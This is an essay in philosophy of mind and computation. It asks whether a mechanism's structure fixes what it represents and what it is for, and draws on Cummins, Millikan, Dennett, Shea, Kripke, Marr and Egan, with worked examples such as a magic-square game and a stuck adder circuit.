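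Her dilemma seems decisive against anyone who hopes to derive targets from the program alone, but it doesn't show that the program is useless as evidence. Johnson's program stores the grades in an array with room for five, and on its last pass the loop tries to store a sixth, which she notes would probably crash the program in some common languages. An investigator who had never seen the word "Average" would still suspect a bug. A teacher might want to divide by six, perhaps to count a missing sixth assignment as zero, but would have no reason to write past the end of the array.

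Cummins takes up the problem in "Target Fixation", a later chapter of his book that Johnson quotes at length. He sets two requirements for a theory of functions. It must allow the same type of representation to have different functions on different occasions, because otherwise nobody could apply a representation of an elm to a beech by mistake. It must also allow a system to do well with an inaccurate representation, as the mouse does. He meets the first requirement by assigning the function to the intender, so each representation inherits its function from the mechanism that produced it.

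This explains how two copies of one matrix can have different targets, but not how an intender gets its own function. Millikan thinks Cummins relies on a naturalistic theory of purpose such as hers, which derives a mechanism's function from what evolution selected it to do. If she is right about this, the target depends on history as well as the program.

### One program for two games

One could reply that a long and complicated program will at least show which game it plays. A simple game shows why it might not. Two players take turns to claim numbers from 1 to 9, using each number only once, and the winner is the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15. The possible winning sets are easy to find if we arrange the numbers in a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum:

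$$\begin{array}{ccc}2&7&6\\9&5&1\\4&3&8\end{array}$$

Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15. In a 3×3 magic square, these sets are the three rows, three columns and two diagonals, which are also the winning lines in noughts and crosses. Claiming a number is therefore equivalent to marking its square, and any strategy for one game is a strategy for the other.

Now consider a program with nine storage cells, which together make up the variable X17. Each cell is either empty or holds a mark for the program or for its opponent. The program also has a list of the eight winning triples. It takes a cell number as input, gives a cell number as output, and stops when one side has marked all three cells in a triple. Here is a game that the program wins:

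| Turn | Cell marked | In the number game | In noughts and crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 5 | Claims 5 | Takes the centre |
| Opponent | 7 | Claims 7 | Takes the top middle |
| Program | 2 | Needs 8 to make 15 with 2 and 5 | Threatens a diagonal |
| Opponent | 8 | Claims 8 to prevent this | Blocks at the bottom right |
| Program | 4 | Can win with either 6 or 9 | Threatens a diagonal and the left column |
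| Opponent | 9 | Claims 9 | Blocks the left column |
| Program | 6 | Wins with 4, 5 and 6 | Completes the diagonal |

The cells go through the same changes whichever game the players have in mind. X17 is supposed to represent which numbers each player has claimed in the number game, or which squares each player has marked in noughts and crosses, but no instruction in the program refers to only one of these.

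It can matter which of these games X17 is for. Suppose the number game is being played in one room and noughts and crosses in another. In both, the program's side has made the moves corresponding to cells 5 and 2. The opponent in the number game has claimed 7 and 8, while the opponent in noughts and crosses has marked the top middle and bottom middle, which correspond to cells 7 and 3. If X17 shows the opponent in cells 7 and 3, it is correct if it is for noughts and crosses and wrong if it is for the number game. Cummins's qualification that the world fixes the current position doesn't settle which game X17 is for, because the world contains a current position for each game.

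Jerry Fodor had used a similar example in 1978. He pointed out that a program that plays chess and one that simulates a war might be identical once compiled, so that computers running them would go through the same steps. This would be an extraordinary coincidence for programs of that size, but Fodor needed only the possibility, since he was arguing that the procedures a program carries out do not determine what its terms refer to. The number game shows the same thing without relying on a coincidence, and it is simple enough to check by hand.

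A defender of Cummins might say that the real target is what the two games share, namely a position in an abstract game with nine items and eight winning triples. The program probably does determine this much. But an abstract game has no current position until somebody plays it, so we can't use this target to judge whether a particular state of X17 is an error. The defender would have to add that the target is the position in *this* game, and would then need something outside the program to identify the game.

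The way the program checks for a win could still be good evidence. If it adds three numbers and compares the result with 15, that favours the number game. If it gives each cell a row and a column and looks for three in a line, that favours noughts and crosses. Neither clue is conclusive, because a programmer who knows about the magic square might use the sum as a quick test for a line. If the program only checks a list of triples, the best guess would be noughts and crosses, because many more people play it. That guess relies on a fact about people, and an investigator who had never encountered either game couldn't make it.

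Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, says something similar about Cummins's archaeologist, who finds that the states of an ancient machine correspond to sums. Knoll thinks the correspondence doesn't help explain how the machine works, but is a clue that its designer intended it for adding. The program here offers the same kind of clue, except that its states correspond equally well to two games.

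### The rule for reading a representation

Even if we know the program is for noughts and crosses, we don't know which cell stands for which square. There are eight ways to place the nine numbers on the grid so that the winning triples lie along the lines, because we can rotate the magic square by quarter turns and reflect it. Cell 2 is the top left corner in the square above, but a different corner in some of the others. A state with a single mark in cell 2 therefore has the same structure as a board with a single mark in *any* corner.

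This is a small instance of Millikan's objection that isomorphism leaves content undetermined. If nothing but isomorphism mattered, the state would represent all four boards equally, and it couldn't be wrong about which corner the player had marked. Millikan says that we also need a rule of projection, which specifies what each part of the representation stands for and which of the relations among the parts count. Let $r$ be a representation and $t$ its target. As Millikan reads him, Cummins counts $r$ as correct if there is *some* structure-preserving rule $\rho$ for which

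$$\rho(r)=t$$

Millikan requires the equation to hold for one particular rule.

Without such a restriction, isomorphism is very easy to find. Millikan makes this point in reply to Cummins, who writes as if a paper map simply is or is not isomorphic to Chicago. She says there are indefinitely many ways to pick out a set of objects from the ink and paper, and indefinitely many relations among those objects. In the limit, she says, we could treat any object as an image of any other. Calling the map isomorphic to Chicago makes sense only if we already have a scheme for reading maps.

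The scheme can depend on relations across a set of representations rather than on the structure within a single one. Millikan's example is the dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar. Turning the dance by 20 degrees turns the direction it indicates, relative to the sun, by 20 degrees. A single dance has little structure that resembles a landscape, but the set of possible dances corresponds to the set of possible directions. To find this kind of correspondence, an engineer would have to compare many stored states rather than examine just one, and see how each affected the rest of the machine.

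Millikan holds that the right rule comes from the *consumer*, the part of the system that uses the representation. Suppose our program has a display routine that draws the mark in cell 2 at the top left of the screen. If the opponent marked the top right corner and the input routine recorded this in cell 2, the screen will show the mark in the wrong place. The input routine failed to produce a state that the display routine could use, which it was supposed to do. Cummins holds that an application can be correct even if the system can't use the representation, for instance because it is upside down in relation to the user. Millikan finds this peculiar, since using a "correct" representation could then make the system break down.

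Her objection only partly helps those who want to read targets from programs. The consumer is usually part of the program, so an investigator who can't interpret a state on its own can often interpret it by looking at the routines that use it. But those routines don't provide a standard of correctness. Suppose one routine in Σ stores each piece's position as row and then column, while another reads the numbers as column and then row. The second routine will read a bishop stored at (2,6) as being at (6,2). The investigator can see that the routines disagree, but can't tell from the disagreement which one is at fault, because a programmer could fix the problem by changing either.

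Millikan has an answer to this, but it relies on facts outside the program. In her theory, a representation's target depends on how evolution or learning designed the consumer to use the representation, not on how the consumer actually uses it. For Σ, we would presumably have to ask which convention the programmers had adopted.

Millikan ended her discussion of the chess position by asking what makes the matrix a correct or incorrect representation of the current position if, as Cummins holds, the consumer's reading isn't automatically the right one. Cummins replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Reply to Millikan* (2000). His main reason for keeping content separate from use goes back to the 1996 book. According to *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008), he argued there that theories that define content by use make scientific explanations empty. We would like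 to say that Σ played well because its matrix represented the board accurately. If "accurately" only meant "in the way that enables Σ to play well", we would have explained nothing.

This is a serious objection to the view that content is whatever the system actually does with a representation, but it is less effective against Millikan. She asks what the consumer is supposed to do with the matrix, and Σ could use an inaccurate matrix and still win through luck or an opponent's blunder. Accuracy and success therefore differ on her account, and saying that accuracy led to success is informative.

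*Representation and unexploited content* (2006), by Cummins and several co-authors, adds the argument that a representation can have content that the system containing it is not yet able to exploit, and that theories like Millikan's can't allow for this. In Σ's endgame, for example, a bishop and a knight can force checkmate only in a corner of the bishop's colour. A square's colour depends on whether its row and column numbers add up to an even or an odd number. Σ's bishop is at (2,6), which gives 8, and the corner next to the enemy king is at (1,8), which gives 9. The matrix therefore contains the information that this is the wrong corner, even if Σ has no routine that uses it. A programmer could add such a routine without changing the matrix.

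Cummins is probably right that a representation's content can exceed what the system can currently do with it, and the example supports this claim. But the matrix gives the bishop's colour only if its two numbers stand for a row and a column, so the example doesn't show that content is independent of every rule for reading. Millikan could say that Σ's other routines already establish that rule, and that the colour of the square follows from it. Millikan is also right that isomorphism alone doesn't give a representation a definite content.

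Millikan and Cummins disagree less about targets. Both hold that a mechanism that produces representations has a definite job on each occasion, and that a representation is correct or mistaken relative to that job. Millikan derives the job from natural selection or learning, while Cummins, in his discussion of variables, derives it from the assumptions built into the system's design. An engineer who has only Σ's code, with X17 in place of CURRENT_POSITION, has to infer those assumptions from how the routines fit together.

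## Where does a mechanism's purpose come from?

An engineer with no documentation might work out that X17 holds something lasting and X18 something provisional, and still ask what makes it true that X17's purpose is to hold the current position. It could be X17's role in the program today, the past successes that led people to copy the program, or what somebody wants the program to do. Philosophers have built theories of function on all three. These theories can assign different purposes to the same device, and examining its structure reveals much more about its purpose under some theories than under others.

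### What a part does for the whole

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) presents the theory that needs the least history. One of its examples is an assembly line. We explain how the line builds its product by dividing the work into tasks and showing how the tasks combine. A worker does many things in a day, but the worker's function on the line is whichever task we cite in the explanation. In general, a part *x* of a system *s* has the function of doing φ, relative to an analysis of how *s* does ψ, if *x* can do φ and the analysis correctly explains how *s* does ψ partly by citing that ability. Philosophers call φ a causal-role function.

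Someone who examines a mechanism's structure is well placed to find its causal-role functions. Cummins also gives the example of a circuit diagram, in which each symbol stands for any object with a certain capacity and the lines show how those capacities combine.

The difficulty is that a system has many capacities we could choose to analyse. The heart pumps blood, but it also throbs. If we want to explain how the circulatory system makes a throbbing noise at different speeds, the heart's function in that explanation is to throb. Cummins replied that such an explanation has little point. He thought an analysis is more interesting when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the ability of the whole and different in kind, so that the explanation depends mostly on how the parts are organised. Small noises need hardly any organisation to add up to a large noise, while parts that store ones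 and zeros need a great deal to solve logic problems. He admitted that this is a matter of degree.

Anyone could apply this standard to an unlabelled circuit, and it would favour calling the circuit an adder rather than a heater. It would not distinguish an adder used to total a shop's sales from one used to total votes in an election, since both have the same parts in the same arrangement.

The causal-role definition also doesn't allow for failure. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) point out in their introduction to *Millikan and Her Critics* that a causal-role function is always something the item succeeds in doing. If a heart can no longer pump, pumping is no longer its function by this definition, although a doctor would say that the heart is failing to do its job. Cummins acknowledged in a footnote that we may say a device's function is to prevent accidents even if it can't prevent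 them, because we have in mind what someone intended. He left such cases out because brains have no designer and nobody knows who designed the devices that archaeologists dig up. That was sensible for a theory of scientific explanation, but it removes the notion of purpose that we would need to call a matrix or an adder faulty.

### What earlier copies did

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed defining a thing's function by its history. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) reports his definition as follows: F is a function of S if F is a consequence of S's being there, and S is there because it does F. For example, pumping blood is a function of hearts because hearts pump blood, and there are hearts today because hearts pumped blood in the past.

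Wright's definition covers too much. Shea repeats a well-known counterexample in which a leaking hose emits gas that poisons everyone who comes near enough to mend it. The hose keeps leaking because the gas stops anyone from mending it, so on Wright's definition leaking gas is its function.

Ruth Millikan's theory excludes the hose by requiring copying. In the version that Ryder and colleagues quote, an item has a *proper function* F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F partly because of the features it copied, and if it exists because they did F. An item can also derive a proper function from the mechanism that made it. A chameleon's skin may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because that is what the colour-changing mechanism is for. Derived functions matter for computers, which constantly enter states that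 no machine has been in before. The faulty chess matrix R<sub>P3</sub> could be the first of its kind and still derive a function from the routine that built it.

On this theory, a stopped heart is still supposed to pump, because its ancestors' pumping is part of the reason it exists. This makes it easy to define malfunction as having a proper function but not performing it.

Cummins had already argued against using natural selection in this way. His example was the contractile vacuole, which expels excess water from single-celled animals in fresh water. Some of their relatives in the sea have one too, although they have the opposite problem. He thought the vacuole's presence must have the same explanation in both cases, which is that a genetic plan for it arose by mutation. Mutations occur regardless of what the resulting structure does, and he held that selection can only remove bad plans.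 He was right that pumping doesn't cause the mutations that produce hearts. But Millikan needs only the weaker claim that today's hearts would not exist if earlier ones had failed, and the removal of bad plans is enough for that.

If proper functions depend on ancestry, a chip's proper function is not among the features our engineer could detect with a microscope. The layout may be evidence that someone copied a successful design, but a different history could have produced the same layout.

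### What makers and users want

An artefact most obviously gets its purpose from a person. Cummins imagines someone pointing at the upright part of a sundial and asking why it is there. The answer, "because it casts a shadow that shows the time", explains why the part is there by giving the reason someone had for putting it there.

He then changes the story so that a stone fragment fell from a ruined building and lodged in a mosaic of the zodiac, where local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Nobody put it there, but Cummins says that showing the time is still its function, because regular use can give an object a function, just as it can turn a block of wood into a doorstop. That function doesn't explain why the stone is there. So makers and users are separate sources of purpose, and an object can get a purpose from its users alone.

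The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas combine the two through the idea of a *use plan*, a series of actions in which someone uses an object to reach a goal. Roughly, the object's function is the capacity that makes the plan work, provided people have good reason to believe the object has it. A plan for using an adder might be to set two rows of switches, wait a moment and read the row of lamps, counting a lit lamp as 1. This plan settles both the adder's purpose and how to label its voltages, which was left open for the gate that computes either AND or OR.

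An examiner can test whether a proposed plan would work, and this rules out many plans. For example, a device without memory can't keep a running total. But the examiner can't tell from the hardware which of the workable plans anyone has adopted.

### The coin detector in Panama

Daniel Dennett's vending machine example shows how a mechanism's purpose can change while its hardware stays the same. An American soft-drink machine contains a device for accepting quarters, which Dennett calls a "two-bitser". When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a physical state, Q, and accepts the coin. Certain worthless metal discs also put it into Q, and it sometimes rejects a real quarter. We call these mistakes because the people who designed, built, own and use the device want it to detect quarters. Without these people, Dennett says, we would have no grounds for calling it a quarter detector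 rather than a detector of quarters and discs.

Now somebody ships the device to Panama. Panama has a coin called the quarter-balboa, and vending machines can't tell those minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. A person can tell them apart by the design and lettering. The device, with no adjustment at all, can therefore earn its living by accepting quarter-balboas. In its new job the same physical events receive the opposite verdicts:

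| Coin inserted | State of the device | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| American quarter | Q | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Q | Mistake | Correct |
| Worthless disc of the right kind | Q | Mistake | Mistake |

Suppose the device has a counter, which stands at 1,435,792 after ten years of American service, and nobody resets it before the device goes to Panama. Dennett asks whether the device's first acceptance there correctly detects a quarter-balboa or wrongly reports another quarter. He answers, with Millikan, that it depends on why the device is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is already its function, whatever the counter reads. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, and the device acquires the new function only when someone sees that it is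 useful and starts using it.

Dennett notes that nothing intrinsic to the transported device would distinguish it from one that the Panamanian government had ordered specially. The two devices would be physically identical but have different purposes, so architecture alone can't determine purpose. Dennett reports that several of his opponents objected that an artefact's purpose is only a manner of speaking, while insisting that human thoughts are different. This objection doesn't support reading purposes off circuits, because it denies that the circuits really have purposes.

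The structure is still informative. An examiner could test the device with many objects to find the range of weights, widths and materials it accepts. The examiner could then narrow the candidates to a handful by using a catalogue of the world's coins, which is information from outside the device.

### Robust outcomes and devices made by chance

Nicholas Shea calls an output F of a system a *robust outcome function* if the system produces F in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. F is a *stabilised function* if producing it has systematically helped the system's kind to evolve, has led the system to learn to produce it, or has helped an organism to stay alive. A *task function* is a robust outcome that is also either stabilised or intentionally designed. An examiner can see whether an outcome is robust, but not whether it was stabilised or designed.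 Shea includes design because people can build things that no feedback would ever stabilise, such as a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up.

His illustration is a simple robot that moves along a line. One register, *r*, tracks its distance from a starting point. Another holds a fixed value, *t*. The robot subtracts one from the other,

$$\delta = t - r$$

and the result sets the speed of its wheels. When δ reaches zero the robot stops, at a place we can call T. If someone pushes it away from T, δ changes and the robot drives back. An engineer who knew only the circuit and the wheels could work out that the robot ends up at T from a wide range of starting points, so this half of the task function is visible in the structure.

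Shea supposes that an earthquake strikes an engineer's workshop and by chance assembles an identical robot, which also drives to T. Then a random event alters *t*, and the robot starts driving to a different place, T′. Nothing so far determines whether it has gone wrong or has a new destination that it reaches correctly. Now suppose that there is a power source at T and that the robot recharged there before *t* changed. Reaching T is then part of why the robot is still running, so if it later drives to T′, it has failed.

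The robot therefore acquires a purpose by recharging, although its control circuit hasn't changed. Shea accepts that a creature formed by chance has no correct or incorrect representations when it first comes into existence. He considers this a smaller problem than the one facing theories that require evolution, which imply that such a creature would have none even after a long life of learning.

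A forward-looking theory defines a thing's function as whatever effect will help it survive or reproduce, without appealing to history. Shea discusses one such proposal, by Paul Griffiths. An investigator could perhaps estimate these effects from the structure and a description of the surroundings. But almost any effect would help in some circumstances, so the theory yields too many functions unless we use history to specify which circumstances count. Shea adds that a future benefit can't explain why the mechanism does what it does now.

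A more basic objection is that science may not need the notions of success and failure. Rupert (2021), in a reply to Shea that is also called *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that psychologists explain patterns of behaviour whether or not the behaviour succeeds at anything. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name pieces of furniture. A good explanation of this will mention representations, even though writing "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. If Rupert is right, some explanations of what a mechanism represents can ignore what it is for, which would make purpose less important to science but no easier to identify.

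Garson argues in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms* that mechanisms have proper functions, and that proper functions require the right history. On this view, if a molecule-for-molecule copy of you came into existence spontaneously, its heart would pump blood but would not have a *mechanism for* pumping. By the same reasoning, an adder assembled by an earthquake would contain no mechanism for adding.

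The natural reply is that such a device computes without having a proper function. With a suitable labelling, it gives the correct sum for every pair of inputs, and would do so even for pairs that nobody tries, so it meets the causal condition that rules out the warming stone. Gualtiero Piccinini requires a computing system to have computing as its function, but Elber-Dorozko notes in *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?* that he defines functions by what parts currently contribute, not by their evolutionary past. The reply seems right, but it does little to weaken Garson's position, since he grants that the duplicate's heart pumps. The earthquake's adder likewise adds, but adding isn't its purpose, so it would not be malfunctioning if a loose wire stopped it from adding.

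### The adder that cannot carry

A loose wire in an ordinary adder is harder to judge. Take a circuit that adds two three-digit binary numbers. Each place receives one digit from each number and a carry from the place to its right. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these are 1, and it sends a carry to the left if at least two of them are 1. Now suppose that a short circuit holds the carry line at 0. Given 011 and 001 (3 and 1), the circuit should return 100, which is 4, but it returns 010:

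| Place | Digits in | Carry in, sound adder | Output | Carry in, stuck adder | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twos | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With no carries, each place simply outputs 1 when exactly one of its two digits is 1. The circuit has become a perfect device for *bitwise exclusive-or*, which applies XOR to each pair of digits separately. The two operations are closely related:

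$$a + b = (a \oplus b) + 2\,(a \wedge b)$$

Here ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, and ∧ puts a 1 in each place where both numbers have a 1. In the example, ⊕ gives 2 and ∧ gives 1, so the sum is 2 + 2. If we ignore any carry out of the fours place, for which the circuit has no output, the stuck circuit gives the right sum for 36 of the 64 possible pairs of inputs. Judged as an exclusive-or device, it gives the right output for all 64 pairs.

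Whether anything is broken depends on the theory of function. In causal-role terms, adding isn't the circuit's function because it can't add, and the gates that produce carries contribute nothing to what it does. On Millikan's theory, if a factory copied the circuit from earlier ones because those added, it is supposed to add, and it malfunctions. Exclusive-or is also a simple way to scramble a message with a secret key, because applying the same key a second time restores the original. Someone who buys a crate of rejected adders for this purpose has devices that work. The factory and the buyer can agree about all of this, because an object that fails at the job it was made for may still do its current job well.

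Considering only the physical mechanism doesn't always avoid the dispute. In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2014) argues that a mechanism that is working correctly in the physical sense can't miscompute merely because a programmer or other outsider made an error. That is a good reason not to blame a processor for a bug in its program, but it doesn't help with the stuck adder, where the dispute is about whether the circuit is working correctly in the physical sense. Whether a short circuit counts as damage depends on whether the line was supposed to carry a signal. Dewhurst later went further in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020), arguing that "miscomputation" is a misleading name for the various things people use it to describe. On that view the stuck adder makes no computational mistake, though we could still say that it doesn't do what its owner wants.

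The idle carry wiring is strong evidence about the circuit's origin. Three XOR gates are enough for bitwise exclusive-or on three-digit numbers. A standard adder without a final carry output needs nine gates, so if someone built this circuit for exclusive-or, six of the nine are useless. Suppose that one adder in a thousand has this fault, while only one exclusive-or device in a hundred thousand contains a complete carry chain that can't carry. The structure then favours "made as an adder" by a hundred to one, before we consider how common each kind of device is.

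The short circuit's appearance is also evidence of whether it was intended. A splash of solder across two tracks looks like an accident, while a neat wire between them suggests somebody wanted to disable the carries. Some arithmetic circuits have a control input that suppresses the carries, so the same gates can perform either operation.

All this evidence concerns what the maker intended. It is much weaker evidence of what the circuit is for now, because the buyer's devices contain the same idle gates as those still in the factory's reject bin.

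### Kripke's argument about machines

Saul Kripke argued that the problem affects every machine, including those that seem to work. His argument appeared in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, where he invented a function called "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The function quus gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has therefore given the answers that quus requires. Kripke asked what makes it true that this person meant addition, so that the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5. One might point to a calculating machine as a model, because it seems to have addition built into it.

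Kripke answered that a real machine is finite and imperfect. It gives only finitely many answers before it wears out, and infinitely many functions fit those answers but differ on larger numbers. It also breaks down. As Feser (2012) restates the argument in *Kripke contra computationalism*, we call a stuck gear or a melted component a fault because we have a certain program in mind. Relative to some eccentric program, the machine with the stuck gear is working correctly, and a machine whose gear turns freely has failed. We can't tell from the machine's behaviour alone which program to judge it by, and according to Kripke, the designer's intentions determine this.

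Both the stuck adder and its working counterpart fit this description. We can call the working adder a faulty exclusive-or device in which somebody forgot to disable the carry line. That would be a silly way to describe most adders, but only because we know why people make them.

In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler replies that the usual definition of physical computation can escape the criticism without becoming circular. One way to try this is to ask what the machine would do if its parts kept behaving as they do now and it had unlimited time and memory. A large adder built from identical stages would then compute addition rather than quus, because its stages respond to digits the same way however large the number is. This is a good answer to the worry about finite machines. But when we apply the method to the stuck adder, the short circuit remains and the result is exclusive-or.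 To get addition, we would have to imagine the short circuit removed, and the method gives us no reason to call that a repair.

The difference between those two results matches the two meanings of "function" that John Burgess finds in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, activity and purpose. He considers the ambiguity highly relevant to Kripke's criticisms. Stabler's kind of reply has a good chance of success if "function" means activity, but if it means purpose, Kripke's conclusion that the standard comes from outside the machine stands, at least for artefacts.

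Engineers sometimes build error checking into a machine by installing three copies of a circuit and a voting circuit that overrules whichever copy disagrees with the other two. If one of three adders has a stuck carry line, the vote will expose it. The voting circuit is useful evidence of the machine's purpose, because nobody builds one without regarding disagreement as a fault. But it doesn't show that a machine can contain its own standard of correctness, so it doesn't refute Kripke. Two adders with the same fault would outvote a sound one, and whether this counts as a failure again depends on what the whole assembly is for.

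Kripke went too far if he meant that only a designer could supply the standard for correct operation. Hearts can malfunction, and Millikan's theory explains how this is possible by appeal to their history rather than anyone's intentions. Her theory faces a version of the same puzzle, because past performances are also finite and fit more than one function. A defender can reply that people kept copying adding machines because they produced sums, and that the exception that distinguishes quus from plus never helped sell one. Either way, the history lies outside the machine's present structure.

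*Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* extends Kripke's argument to the definition of computers as physical machines for performing computations, and warns that we may never know just what computers are unless someone solves the problem. This seems exaggerated. The argument leaves us without a definition only if physics alone has to explain the word "for", and people who build computers know what they are building them for.

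### Evolutionary history and the study of brains

Brains have no builders who can say what they are for, so an account of their purpose has to rely more on their history. Neuroscientists now often train a machine-learning model on a task that humans can do, then compare its internal activity with recordings from brains. Elber-Dorozko describes a well-known case in which Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained a model to sort pictures of objects into eight categories. Without any training on brain data, the model's highest layer predicted about 48.5 per cent of the variation in the activity of individual neurones in a visual area of monkeys' brains, across 1,600 images. This was about twice as much as models not trained on the task could predict. A natural conclusion is that the brain recognises objects in a similar way.

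Elber-Dorozko argues that the conclusion is safe only if the brain has a sub-system dedicated to the ability, and that it probably has one only if evolution or development produced that ability as such. She asks us to imagine a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator as a model of it. Both devices warm up when connected to electricity, so their activity will match to some extent. But the scientist has missed that the bulb produces heat through a mechanism somebody designed to produce light.

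Chess is her example of a side effect in humans. Brains did not evolve to play it, so a program built only for chess is unlikely to work the way a human player's brain does. An ability can also be too narrow. Telling zebras from tigers surely helped our ancestors to survive, but a model that learns only this task might do it by calling everything black and white a zebra. That wouldn't work for people, who also have to tell zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings. Even the eight-category model may have been trained on the wrong task, since its pictures showed objects against unrelated backgrounds.

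She argues that the recordings won't necessarily reveal a mistake, because correlations are easy to find. Many researchers had reported finding "action-values", running estimates of how good each choice is, in the brain. She and Yonatan Loewenstein built a decision-making model without action-values, and the standard analyses still found them.

Her argument has a weakness that she partly acknowledges. It is often hard to know what an ability evolved for, and one can describe the same evolutionary pressure broadly, as recognising animals, or narrowly, as recognising predators. She relies mainly on negative claims, such as the claim that brains did not evolve to trade stocks, and these are much safer than detailed stories about life in the distant past.

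Elber-Dorozko also concedes that history may not settle what a system computes, and she dismisses duplicates formed by chance mainly because they almost never occur. Her case therefore treats history as evidence. Whether a brain has a sub-system dedicated to some task is a fact about its present organisation, and history helps us guess it before we have mapped that organisation. The inference can also run the other way. If a model of some ability predicted 99 per cent of the variation in neural activity, she would count this as strong evidence that the brain had come to have a sub-system for that ability. But she says a 99 per cent match would not convince us that the brain is calculating the position of Mars relative to Neptune.

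## How much do the surroundings add?

If a mechanism is still in place, an examiner can trace its wires to the sources of its inputs and to the things its outputs act on, and can also study the world in which it operates. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, built this wider view into his method. He distinguished three levels of analysis for an information-processing device. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as neurones. The algorithmic level covers the code the device uses and the steps it follows. The computational level covers the function it computes. An adding machine's function, addition, belongs to the computational level, and its use of binary or Roman numerals belongs to the algorithmic level.

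In his 1982 book *Vision*, Marr wrote that the computational level specifies "what the device does and why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that most commentators have dealt only with the "what". On their reading, the "why" lies in what Marr called physical constraints, which are facts about the device's surroundings that limit which functions would succeed at a given task. Bechtel and Shagrir contrast this with Frances Egan's reading, on which the computational level mainly specifies a mathematical function. Egan also counts Marr's physical constraints as part of the theory, however, so the two readings differ less than the contrast suggests.

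### Finding edges

Marr's theory of how we see edges shows what the "why" involves. An early stage of vision takes in the light intensity at each point of the image on the retina. It first smooths the image, replacing each intensity with a weighted average of those around it, where the weights follow a bell curve (a Gaussian). It then applies the Laplacian, which adds up the second derivatives in the two directions of the image and so measures how the rate of change is itself changing. If $I$ is the image, $G$ the bell curve and $*$ the averaging, the result is

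$$\nabla^2 (G * I)$$

The places of interest are the *zero-crossings*, where this result changes sign. A single row of the image is enough to show why. In the table below, each entry in the bottom row is the sum of a point's two neighbours minus twice the point's own value, which is the simplest stand-in for a second derivative:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
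| Smoothed brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | |

The sign changes between positions 4 and 5, where the brightness rises most steeply.

We need facts about surfaces and light to connect a zero-crossing to the edge of a table, because objects don't appear in the calculation itself. Neighbouring objects often reflect different amounts of light, so brightness tends to change sharply at the boundary between them. Egan adds that when sharp changes occur together at different scales, they usually correspond to a physical change, such as one in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. The same calculation might not help an animal see in a world where light behaved differently.

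According to Bechtel and Shagrir, these facts explain why the visual system computes derivatives and doesn't, say, factorise numbers. But the explanation assumes that the task is finding edges, then shows that differentiation suits it. An examiner who wants to discover the task has to reason from the differentiation to the task, and more than one task may fit. Brightness also changes sharply at the border of a shadow, so an animal could use the same output to find shade.

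### The same filter in an ear

The eight brightness values could instead be the loudness of a sound at eight successive moments. The zero-crossing would then mark the moment when the sound grew fastest. Egan thinks it quite plausible that each sense contains such a filter, and she uses this possibility to distinguish two kinds of content. The filter's *mathematical content*, the numbers its states stand for, is the same in an eye, an ear or a brain in a vat. Its *cognitive content* is what its states represent in the setting where it works, such as light intensities and edges in an eye, and would be different in an ear.

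A little knowledge of the filter's surroundings can reveal its purpose when even complete knowledge of the filter itself can't. An examiner could study the filter for years without learning whether it was for seeing or hearing, then find out by following its input fibres to a retina.

However, the wiring does not always show what a mechanism is for. Egan imagines a mechanism, Visua, that works out depth by comparing the images in the two eyes, and whose states vary with the edges of nearby objects. On a planet where light behaves differently, the states of a physical duplicate, Twin Visua, vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps its owner to see what is nearby. Both mechanisms receive their inputs from eyes and compute the same function, so the examiner would have to study the light on each planet to tell them apart. In Egan's story, a publisher tries to sell one textbook on both planets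 by saying that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category covering both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers there wanted to know how they see edges.

Egan holds that cognitive content depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain, and she keeps this view in her most recent book. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises that book and describes what she calls the ecological component of a theory, which consists of general facts about an organism's normal environment, including which internal states reliably accompany which external things. In her view, these facts and an account of the mechanism are enough to explain why the organism succeeds. Saying that a state represents an edge adds a "gloss", an informal description that connects the theory to the ability we wanted to understand.

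Egan's example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies. In the discussion that followed the summary, she said that a theorist may take the frog's internal state to mean *fly* when explaining the frog's place in its environment, *food* when explaining how it survives, and *small dark moving thing* when explaining how the mechanism works.

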